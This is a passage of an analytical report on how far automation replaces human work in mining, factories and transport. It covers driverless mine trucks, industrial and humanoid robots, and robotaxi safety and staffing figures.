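Removing the driver from the truck takes one person out of danger whether or not the software drives better. The remaining risk is to people who work near the trucks. The Heidaigou mine reported no accidents in 710,000 km after safety staff left the cabs in May 2023, but a fleet with a true rate of one accident per 240,000 km would have about a 5% chance of going that far without one. Komatsu has a longer record, with its trucks having moved 11.5 billion tonnes without an injury that the company attributes to the system.

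Singh describes a simulation based on US accident records in which the probability of a collision during a morning shift was 0.209 for a human-driven fleet and 0.017 for an autonomous one. This 92% reduction depends on the researchers' assumptions about how rarely autonomous trucks fail, so it does not measure safety in the field.

Burgess-Limerick studied incidents that mines reported to regulators. He considers automation a "step change" for safety, but found that poorly designed screens left field staff unaware of what was happening around them. Controllers can have too much to do, and people sometimes take risks because they trust the machines to stop. In one incident, a driverless Rio Tinto train ran into the back of a broken-down train. The workers repairing it got clear before the collision.

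### Drills, trains and control rooms

After haulage, drilling is the most automated job in open pits. Before a blast, a rig drills a pattern of holes for explosives, which is precise and repetitive work. Rio Tinto has 40 autonomous drills, and one controller can plan a whole shift for up to eight of them. People still service the rigs, but in September 2026 the equipment maker Sandvik unveiled a concept drill that has no cab and changes its own bits with a robotic arm.

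Rio Tinto also runs the first fully autonomous long-distance railway for heavy freight. According to the company, the system, AutoHaul, cost $940 million and covers about 1,700 km of track. Its first driverless delivery, in July 2018, took about 28,000 tonnes of ore 280 km to port, the company says. Automation saves little labour per tonne here, because one of these trains carries as much as 93 of the largest trucks. It also makes driving steadier and removes the need to take drivers to and from trains in mid-journey, which used to require almost 1.5 million km of road travel a year.

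Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km from the mines, supervise the trucks, trains and drills, and remotely operate processing plants and port equipment. Remote operation does not always save labour. At Heidaigou, a man who used to work in a dusty cab now loads driverless trucks from an office, which is safer and more comfortable, but the excavator still needs an operator. Companies have begun to automate excavators, dozers and loaders, though automated versions of these remain less common than driverless trucks and drills, according to MINE, a trade magazine.

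### How much of a mine's work this replaces

Greater Nammuldi, a group of three Rio Tinto mines, has about 50 driverless trucks and around 400 workers on site at any time. The trucks now need two controllers instead of the roughly 50 drivers they would otherwise need per shift.

If all 400 workers are on duty at once, automation has reduced a workforce of 450 to 402, saving 11% of the hours. If the 400 include a day crew and a night crew, the trucks would have needed 100 drivers, and the saving is 96 workers out of 500, or 19%. Replacing drill operators saves only another 1% to 2%, because Rio Tinto's 40 drills are spread over seven sites, or about six per site.

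Better supervision software would save little more labour. The head of CiDi, a Chinese supplier, says that one person can oversee about 100 trucks, according to Soha's *Phát hiện 1.700 xe tải không người lái, hoạt động liên tục*. But going from 25 trucks per controller to 100 reduces the remaining labour only from 4% of the original driving hours to 1%. Small sites can't use such a high ratio. CiDi reports that labour costs for haulage fell by 88% at a quarry with 14 driverless trucks. The remaining 12% equals the wages of 1.7 drivers for every 14 previously needed.

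So at one of the world's most automated mining operations, more than three-quarters of the work remains. The BBC's figures don't divide it by trade, but much of it is work that driverless vehicles do not affect:

- **Maintenance.** Mechanics replace tyres, hoses, engines and worn steel plates, often outdoors and on machines that have failed in different ways. This is the kind of threading, wiring and repair that robot control models find hardest.
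- **Blasting.** Rio Tinto has trucks that calculate and pump the right amount of explosive into each hole. At its Oyu Tolgoi mine in Mongolia, drones save about 15 minutes of a 45-minute safety check. People still have to prepare the blast and deal with charges that fail to explode.
- **Processing plants.** Crushers, conveyors and flotation tanks run continuously under automatic control. Most of the remaining labour is inspection, cleaning and repair.
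- **Exploration.** Software can generate a model of an orebody, but crews still have to take a rig to a remote site and bring back rock samples.

Underground mines are harder to automate than open pits. Satellite signals don't reach them, tunnels leave little room to pass, and a breakdown can block the only way out. Codelco, Chile's state copper company, began using semi-autonomous underground loaders in 2004, four years before its first autonomous trucks. But Li Binghao, who leads a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that underground mines will probably remain semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future. China had 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines at the end of 2025, which accounted for over 65% of production capacity, according to GMT8 Press' *Good news came from the intelligent construction of coal mines* (2026). The label covers mines with technologies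 such as 5G networks and doesn't mean they run without miners.

A vice-president of EACON, another Chinese supplier, told Tech Edition that driverless trucks are harder to use in smaller mines, which tend to have more complex layouts. Suppliers are still trying to automate these mines. EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes six converted trucks at a gold mine, working only by day at first. But tens of millions of people worldwide mine gold, cobalt, gems and other minerals with hand tools or simple machines, far more than large mines employ. Their labour is cheap and they have little capital, so most work hours in world mining would remain unautomated even if every large open pit had driverless trucks.

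### Jobs

Automation has so far changed jobs at the large Australian mines more than it has removed them. Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation. Former truck drivers became controllers, learned to operate excavators or moved to sites with manual trucks. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, some employees left rather than retrain, according to Evans.

This can't continue indefinitely if one controller replaces 25 drivers and other sites automate too. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028. Shane Roulstone, who represents Pilbara workers for a union alliance, also expects job losses eventually.

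### Language models in mines

Almost all the automation described here is classical, and the trucks, drills and trains don't need language models to run. Driverless trucks went on sale 15 years before Google introduced RT-2, and they still rely on maps, positioning, sensors and dispatch software.

Companies' statements about "AI" in mining can obscure which methods they use. Rio Tinto reports using AI to model orebodies, dispatch equipment and predict the results of blasts, but doesn't attribute any of this to a language model. It describes its office "bots" as robotic process automation, which normally follows scripted steps, though their tasks of opening emails, filling in forms and logging maintenance requests sound like work for a language model. The company says one bot saves maintenance staff significant time each shift, but gives no figure.

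Language models are better suited than scripts to documents with no fixed format. They can search a repair manual, turn a mechanic's notes into a work order, compare maintenance plans or extract drilling results from old geological reports. Mining companies have a reason to want this help, since enrolment in mining engineering courses has fallen by more than 60% in ten years, according to Evans. But paperwork is a small part of the work in a mine. If maintenance takes 30% of a mine's hours, mechanics spend an hour and a half of each 12-hour shift on manuals and records, and a language model halves this time, the mine would save just under 2% of its hours. This is far less than driverless trucks saved at Greater Nammuldi. The models could save much more only if they controlled machines that can do the repairs.

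## Automation in manufacturing

Factories began to automate long before mines did, and at the end of 2025 they had about 5 million industrial robots, nearly 900 times the number of autonomous haul trucks. Most of these robots are arms that repeat movements an engineer has programmed, so they count as classical automation. Engineers have begun to use language models to help write those programs. Newer models can control humanoid robots, but these robots do very little paid work so far.

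### Robots by country

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) put the world's stock at 4.66 million robots at the end of 2024, so growth of 9% in 2025 added about 420,000. The other 180,000 or so replaced robots that factories retired.

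The table shows installations and robot density, measured in robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The densities come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
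| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | more than 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

Even South Korea has more than nine factory workers for every robot. The world as a whole has about 66.

The federation used to report a much higher robot density for China. Chea (2025), in *Korea tops robot charts. But why can't it keep the lead?*, cites its 2023 figure of 470, which put China ahead of Germany. The federation now uses employment data from China's economic census, which gives 166 for 2024, according to Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE*. Since China has about 2 million robots, that density implies some 122 million factory workers. China buys more than half of the world's new robots but still has an enormous amount of factory work left to automate.

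The federation expects robot installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. If the stock keeps growing by 9% a year, it will double in about eight years. At today's employment, there would still be 33 workers per robot. These counts understate automation because they leave out other machines that do a great deal of factory work, such as looms, presses and bottling lines.

### Why robots weld cars but rarely wire them

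According to Müller, the electronics industry bought 24% of new robots in 2024, the car industry 23%, and makers of metal goods and machinery 16%. Food companies bought only 4%, and Müller doesn't list clothing separately. About 59% of new robots move materials or load other machines and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, although these figures appear in a passage on Türkiye and may describe only that country.

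Spot welding suits a robot because almost nothing about the job changes. A fixture clamps two stiff steel panels in a known position, so the robot doesn't have to find them by sight or touch. It moves a welding gun to a stored point, closes it on the metal, passes a current through and goes on to the next point. In BMW's body shops each gun makes about 15,000 welds a day, or one every six seconds around the clock, according to BMW Group's *Predictive maintenance*. A few days of programming are therefore worthwhile, because the robot goes on to make millions of welds. Painting robots also follow a stored path, but they stay a short distance from the car's surface. They also spare people from breathing the fumes.

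A car's wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through it, is hard for a robot to install. The harness is limp, so it lies differently each time. A worker has to thread it through openings, find the right connector and push until it clicks, relying more on touch than on sight. Final assembly combines many jobs of this kind, and the next car on the line may have different seats and a different dashboard. Sewing is also hard to automate, because cloth stretches, folds and clings to the layer below, and two pieces have to stay aligned while they move under the needle. Clothing factories also tend to be in countries with low wages, where a sewing robot would save less money.

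Small batches are also difficult, because the cost of preparing a robot for a new part is spread over few parts. If preparation costs *F* and the robot saves *s* on each part, it pays off after *F*/*s* parts. For example, if programming, a gripper and a fixture cost $30,000 and the robot saves 50 cents a part, the company breaks even at 60,000 parts. A car plant that makes one part a minute would recover the cost in 1,000 hours, but a workshop that makes 500 brackets for one customer and 200 hinges for the next would not recover it on either order.

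Müller notes that only a small share of companies use robots. Small and medium-sized firms often lack the engineering skills for machine vision and process design, and system integrators, the specialist companies that could supply those skills, are often the bottleneck.

### A production line without workers

At Hyundai's main plant in Ulsan, South Korea, robots do all the work on the line that makes car bodies. Chea writes that no people are in sight on the line and that such lines have become common.

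Robots can assemble car bodies because the rigid panels come out of a press in the same shape every time and designers can place the joints where a welding gun will reach them. The line also makes the same few bodies for years. Robots put the panels in fixtures, weld them and pass the partly built body to the next station. If every part arrives in the position the program specifies, no one has to make a decision.

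A line like this is empty most of the time, but it still needs technicians to replace worn welding tips, free stuck parts and change the programs for a new model. BMW's software alerts employees when a machine is due for maintenance, but they do the work themselves. The finished shell then goes to final assembly, where people fit the wiring, seats and trim. An empty body line is therefore good evidence that classical automation can replace nearly all the direct labour in one stage of production, but the car factory as a whole still needs workers. Chip factories, which move identical wafers between machines in sealed carriers, come closer to running without workers, but they also depend on technicians.

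### What language models change

Factories used AI before language models existed. BMW predicts faults by using simple statistical models, or more complex algorithms where those aren't enough, to spot unusual readings from machines that finish an engine or motor casing every minute. Such methods do not read text or write programs, and the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* calls them analytical AI.

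Language models can do both, and their clearest use is in preparing machines for new work. An engineer can describe a job in ordinary words, such as taking a casting from the left tray and putting it in the lathe, and the model writes the robot's program. It can also write the code for machine tools, which lists the cutter's positions and speeds. A simulator can run this code and detect collisions before any metal is cut, so the model can correct its mistakes and try again, as it does with other software. An engineer still has to test the program on the real machine, because a worn tool or a badly seated part can cause problems that the simulator missed.

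Cheaper programming makes smaller batches profitable, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the gripper or the fixture. Suppose programming accounts for $12,000 of the $30,000 in the earlier example and a language model saves three-quarters of it. Preparation then costs $21,000, and the company breaks even at 42,000 parts instead of 60,000. For the workshop's 500 brackets to be profitable, the robot would have to handle loose parts without a special fixture, which requires better control of movement. Vision systems already help robots cope with variation in small-batch production, according to Home of Welding's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025*.

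In inspection, a model that can interpret images can look for a defect from a written description, while a narrower system might need many labelled photographs of it. Once trained, the narrower system will usually be faster and cheaper, which matters on a line that produces a part every second. In scheduling, ordinary optimisation software is better at finding the best sequence for hundreds of jobs, but a language model can read an email about a late delivery, add the new constraint and run the software again.

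Faster fault diagnosis could save more, because a stopped machine can idle a whole line. The model searches the error log, the manual and old repair reports, then suggests a cause. If a typical fault takes 25 minutes to diagnose and 35 to repair, halving the diagnosis time shortens the stoppage by 21%. On a line that is stopped 5% of the time, that would raise output by about 1%.

Few manufacturers publish measurements of such savings, so it is hard to tell how close these examples come to ordinary practice.

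### Humanoid robots at BMW

The best-documented humanoid trial took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two robots from the Californian company Figure AI took sheet metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). A conventional robot arm then welded the parts. BMWBLOG's *BMW Deploys Humanoid Robots in Europe for the First Time* (2026) reports that BMW considered the loading job physically exhausting for people and demanding in speed and accuracy.

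Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time over 11 months. That is about one part every 50 seconds, and about three parts per car. This was real production work, but the robots' speed is hard to compare with a person's because a robot or person loading a welding machine has to wait for it to finish.

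The trial's 1,250 hours are less than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 hours a full-time employee works in a year. Figure AI describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so the total equals 125 shifts, or 25 weeks for one robot. Part of the 11 months went to testing before daily running began.

Assembly Magazine reports that the robots had targets for cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions (times when a person has to step in). Interventions matter most for labour savings, but Figure AI's list of highlights omits them. At 72 parts an hour, a robot with the 96% success rate that Gemini Robotics 2.5 achieved at Mercedes-Benz would fail almost three times an hour.

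BMW has continued to use the company's robots. In June 2026 a newer model, Figure 03, took over parts sequencing at Spartanburg, according to *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026). Sequencing means putting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. The work is more varied than loading one welding machine, but a misplaced part is usually easy to pick up again.

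In Leipzig, Germany, BMW is trying a different robot, AEON, from the measuring equipment company Hexagon. BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026) describes plans for two units, which BMW expects to have working in production by the end of 2026. They will work on component manufacturing and on high-voltage batteries, where employees have to wear cumbersome protective gear. AEON can learn a task from 20 demonstrations and changes its own battery in 23 seconds. It has wheels because Hexagon found them faster and more efficient than legs on a flat factory floor, so "humanoid" describes it only partly. Whether such a machine is general-purpose depends on its hands and software, and nobody has yet shown that one AEON can move among a factory's many jobs as an employee does.

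### Deliveries and productive work

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ by a factor of three. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. According to the consultancy Omdia, the Chinese company AgiBot shipped over 5,100 robots, or 39% of the market (China Daily, 2026), which implies a total of about 13,000. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 were produced. The federation's count excludes consumer and military robots, and production figures may include unsold robots.

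Wang estimates that customers had put only about 10% of the humanoid robots built in 2025, or roughly 2,000, to real-world use. Most of these were in small trials, and large, lasting installations with a clear business case were largely absent, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). In the same year, factories installed about 300 conventional robots for each humanoid in real-world use.

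Many buyers were research institutions or companies that used the robots to collect training data. Susanne Bieller, the federation's general secretary, said carmakers were testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant. Outside China, even the best-known manufacturers had delivered very few. Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Apptronik each shipped tens of units in 2025, and Tesla was still testing its robot internally, according to IT Brief Australia. UBTech, a Chinese company that targets industrial customers, shipped about 1,000, according to Omdia.

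Humanoid robot shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, and industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of them, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. These figures show a change in who buys the robots, but they are weaker evidence that the robots are doing industrial work, because a robot that a manufacturer buys to record training data also counts as an industrial shipment. Orders are weaker evidence still, because customers can postpone or cancel them. Better evidence would be hours of production and interventions per hour, reported for a whole fleet over a year.

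Forecasters disagree about how many humanoid robots will ship. Bank of America expects shipments of 1.2 million in 2030, while the firm behind TechRepublic's figures expects up to 500,000. In September 2025, the International Federation of Robotics' *Press conference on World Robotics 2025* (2025) put true multipurpose humanoids far in the future. The models have improved considerably since then, but there are still too few robots in productive use to suggest that factories have found a general replacement for workers.

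### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's price says little about whether it is cheaper than a worker. The cost of doing one hour of a worker's job is

cost = (*P*/*L* + *M* + *wH*/*k*) / (*Hus*),

where *P* is the price including installation, *L* the service life in years, *M* the yearly cost of upkeep and power, and *H* the scheduled hours per year. One technician, who costs *w* an hour, looks after *k* robots. The robot runs for a share *u* of its scheduled hours, at a speed *s* relative to a worker.

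The robot's price is the only input in the table with a published basis. The International Federation of Robotics valued a record year's robot installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 per robot if that figure refers to the 542,000 units installed in 2024. The other inputs are assumptions, including $69,000 for the arm's gripper, fixture, safety fence and programming, $40 an hour for the technician, and a schedule of 4,000 hours a year, or two shifts, for all the robots. The calculation leaves out interest.

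| Assumption | Robot arm | Humanoid | Improved humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price with installation | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Service life | 10 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Upkeep and power per year | $5,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Uptime | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Speed relative to a worker | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Robots per technician | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| **Cost per hour of a worker's job** | **$6** | **$45** | **$22** |

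At $30 an hour including benefits, a worker costs far more than the arm but less than the first humanoid. The arm's advantage depends on steady work. If switching between products leaves it idle for half of its scheduled hours, its cost doubles from $6 to $12 per hour of work.

For the humanoid, speed and supervision matter more than price. Halving its price reduces the cost of an hour of work from $45 to $37, while raising its speed from 50% to 80% of a worker's reduces it to $28. Even if the robot were free, an hour of work would cost $29 because of the technician and upkeep. The assumed speed of 50% may be optimistic, since most robots in Rivière and Denain's survey were slower.

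The same assumptions determine how much labour the robots save. Five of the first humanoids do the work of two people and need one technician, so they cut labour hours by half. Ten improved ones do the work of 6.4 people with one technician, which cuts hours by 84%. Twenty arms replace 19 workers and cut hours by 95%, but only in jobs that stay the same long enough for the arms to be programmed.

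Low wages change the result again. Where a worker costs $6 an hour and a technician $8, the arm costs about $4.40 and the improved humanoid about $17. A clothing factory there would have little reason to buy the humanoid even if it could sew.

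## Automation in transport

A car is easier to control than a humanoid robot because driving software only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and the car should touch nothing but the road. Driving is still difficult because other road users are unpredictable and collisions are irreversible. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have nevertheless become an ordinary service in several large cities, while driverless trucks still carry very little freight.

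### How a driverless car works

Most driverless cars use three kinds of sensor. Cameras pick out colours and writing, such as a red light or a road sign. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Radar measures speed directly and works better than cameras or lidar in rain and fog.

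The software finds the car's position by matching lidar readings to a stored map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Neural networks then turn the sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position and speed, and predict several paths that each object might take. Finally, a planner generates possible paths for the car and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = Σ *pᵢCᵢ*,

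where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i* and *Cᵢ* is its cost. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 2% chance of stepping out. Keeping the same speed costs nothing if she waits but 1,000 points if she steps out, so its expected cost is 20. If slowing down costs 5 points either way, the car slows down. If the chance were only 0.2%, keeping the same speed would have an expected cost of 2, and the car would carry on. The cycle repeats many times a second.

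### Language-model methods in driving

Separate modules can lose information. If the perception software labels a police officer only as a pedestrian, the fact that she is waving traffic through a red light may not reach the planner. End-to-end systems avoid this by using one network to turn sensor readings into a path. Tesla trains such a network on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

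In 2024, Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, applied the approach to a language model in a research model called EMMA. EMMA used a version of Google's Gemini and, like RT-2, wrote its actions as text. It received camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent positions, and wrote the coordinates to drive to next. But it could process only a few images at a time, used no lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

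The foundation model that Waymo described in December 2025 still uses all three kinds of sensor. A fast network combines their readings, while a slower vision-language model, adapted from Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Another network uses both outputs to predict other road users' movements and propose a path, and separate software checks that path before the car follows it. Waymo trains large versions of these networks in data centres, then trains smaller versions to imitate them and runs the smaller ones in the car.

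Other companies have built vision-language-action models for driving. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then generates a path. In NVIDIA's tests, the reasoning improved planning accuracy by up to 12% in difficult situations. Each cycle took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. The Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPeng sell cars with models of this kind, but a person has to supervise them.

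Developers also use AI to simulate driving. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu launched Apollo World in November 2026 to generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, with camera and lidar data. Baidu's real fleet drives more than three times as far each day, so the simulator is probably most useful for situations that are rare or dangerous on real roads.

Robotaxis are therefore only partial evidence that current AI methods can automate transport. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before any vision-language-action model existed. It still uses human drivers to map each new city before offering rides there, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Tesla relies far more on one learned model and uses cameras without lidar, but its cars have driven a much shorter distance without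 supervision.

### The size of the robotaxi services

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city, which add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles.

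The table compares Waymo with Tesla and Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. The Apollo Go figures come from Baidu (2026) and the company's August announcement. The Tesla figures come from TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) and Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026).

| Service | Cities or markets | Total distance without a human driver | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 | 271 million miles by June 2026 | about 50 million miles a quarter |
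| Apollo Go | 30, including test sites | over 149 million miles by August 2026 | 21 million miles in the third quarter, possibly including supervised driving |
| Tesla | 8 | 3.1 million miles by 18 October 2026 | 2.7 million miles in the last three months of that period |

Tesla's recent growth is the fastest. Its total in July was only 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this figure might include supervised driving. It probably does, because otherwise the fleet would have had to drive about five times as far per day as it did between July and October.

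Vehicle registrations can also overstate a service's size, because a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers (Teslarati, *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis without a steering wheel, in Texas by late November, but riders had seen only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

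### Are driverless cars safer than people?

The main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For comparison, the researchers used police records, corrected for unreported crashes, to estimate how many crashes human drivers in the same areas would have had over the same distance on similar streets.

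*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reductions at 96% for intersection crashes, 92% for crashes with pedestrians, and 82% for crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. Crashes with suspected serious injuries fell by 85%.

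Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles and added Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, El Español reports. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

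Waymo has an interest in these results, but evidence from insurers supports them. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

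The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'.

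The evidence has other limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's whole distance would produce only about three deaths, so even a large difference in the risk of death would be hard to detect. Waymo's main comparison also leaves out freeways.

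These results don't apply to other companies' software, and freely available software is evidently not enough to make a safe robotaxi. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track for *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). It had only six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

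Tesla reports no injuries in its 3.1 million unsupervised miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, the record is very unlikely to be luck. But Tesla chose the roads, and its cars have mostly avoided high speeds. In the 43 robotaxi crashes it had reported to the federal road safety regulator, the median pre-crash speed was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The regulator is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools.

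### Recalls and breakdowns

Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some of them illegally passed stopped school buses. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, at about 6 mph according to the company. Waymo also suspended freeway driving for more than two months and resumed it at the end of July, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

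The largest breakdown of 2026 happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March, when more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time, many in moving traffic. Nobody was hurt, but some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to get out, according to Spooky (2026) in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. China then suspended new robotaxi permits until July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

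Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts. By early September Baidu still had not explained the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when many of its cars stopped after a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco.

Crash rates don't measure the risk that robotaxis sharing software and a network will all stop at the same moment. A city's human taxi drivers almost never do, because people make mistakes independently. Stopping is usually the safest response for one car, but 100 stopped cars can block an ambulance, and a city that depended on robotaxis would lose much of its transport if they all stopped at once.

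### How many work hours robotaxis save

Robotaxis need cleaners, mechanics, remote helpers and people to rescue stranded cars. Waymo's remote helpers don't normally steer. When a car can't reliably determine, for example, whether it can pass a blocked lane, a helper looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

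Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. That is about 73 stops an hour across the state. If each stop took five minutes of a helper's time, six helpers would be busy on average. Most of the staff under Waymo's staffing ratio would therefore be waiting, covering busy periods or doing other work.

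The share of hours saved is

saving = 1 − (24/*N* + *c*)/*d*,

where *N* is the number of cars per helper, *c* is the hours of cleaning, charging, repair and rescue per car per day, and *d* is the hours of human driving that each car replaces per day. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California that quarter. With about 2,100 cars, that is 21 rides per car per day. If a human driver gives two rides an hour, *d* is 10.5. The table assumes that *c* is 1.5 and that helpers work around the clock.

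| Cars per helper | Helper hours per car per day | All staff hours per car per day | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25.5 | −143% |
| 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 63% |
| 43 (Waymo's ratio) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 83% |

At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per remote helper, depot work takes more time than remote help. Raising the ratio to 100 would increase the saving by only 3 percentage points, while halving depot work would increase it by 7. If each car needs three hours of depot work instead of 1.5, the saving falls to 66%.

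Hubbard found that the need for remote help rises with miles driven, not with rides given, so driving without passengers adds to the work. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

Robotaxis could replace few paid drivers so far. If a driver completes two rides an hour, 500,000 robotaxi rides a week replace 250,000 hours of driving, or about 6,250 full-time drivers, before subtracting support staff. Most car journeys have no paid driver. A robotaxi that takes a child to school may save a parent's time, but it doesn't reduce the transport sector's work hours.

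### Driverless trucks

Automating long-distance trucks could save more paid labour, because their drivers spend many hours on similar roads and the law limits their hours. Aurora, an American company, expects its trucks to cover more than 250,000 miles a year, compared with 100,000 to 125,000 for a truck with one driver. It plans to charge about $0.85 a mile for the driving, while a human driver costs about $1.00, according to Yahoo Finance's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*.

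Early in 2026, Aurora reported 250,000 driverless miles, the distance it aims for one truck to drive in a year. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than half a day. Aurora expected to have about 200 trucks by late 2026, 1,000 by the end of 2027 and 30,000 by 2030, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). The finanzen.at article *Aurora* (2026) reports that late hardware and quality checks have slowed assembly.

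Aurora still had only $3 million in sales in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $234 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). It expects sales to reach an annual rate of $80 million by the end of the year, almost seven times the third-quarter rate. With 200 trucks, that would be $400,000 per truck, or $1.60 a mile at 250,000 miles. Since this is nearly twice Aurora's planned price for the driving alone, the target probably also includes payment for the trucks and fuel.

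If 30,000 driverless trucks each did the work of two drivers, they would replace 60,000 of the roughly 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in the United States, or under 3%.

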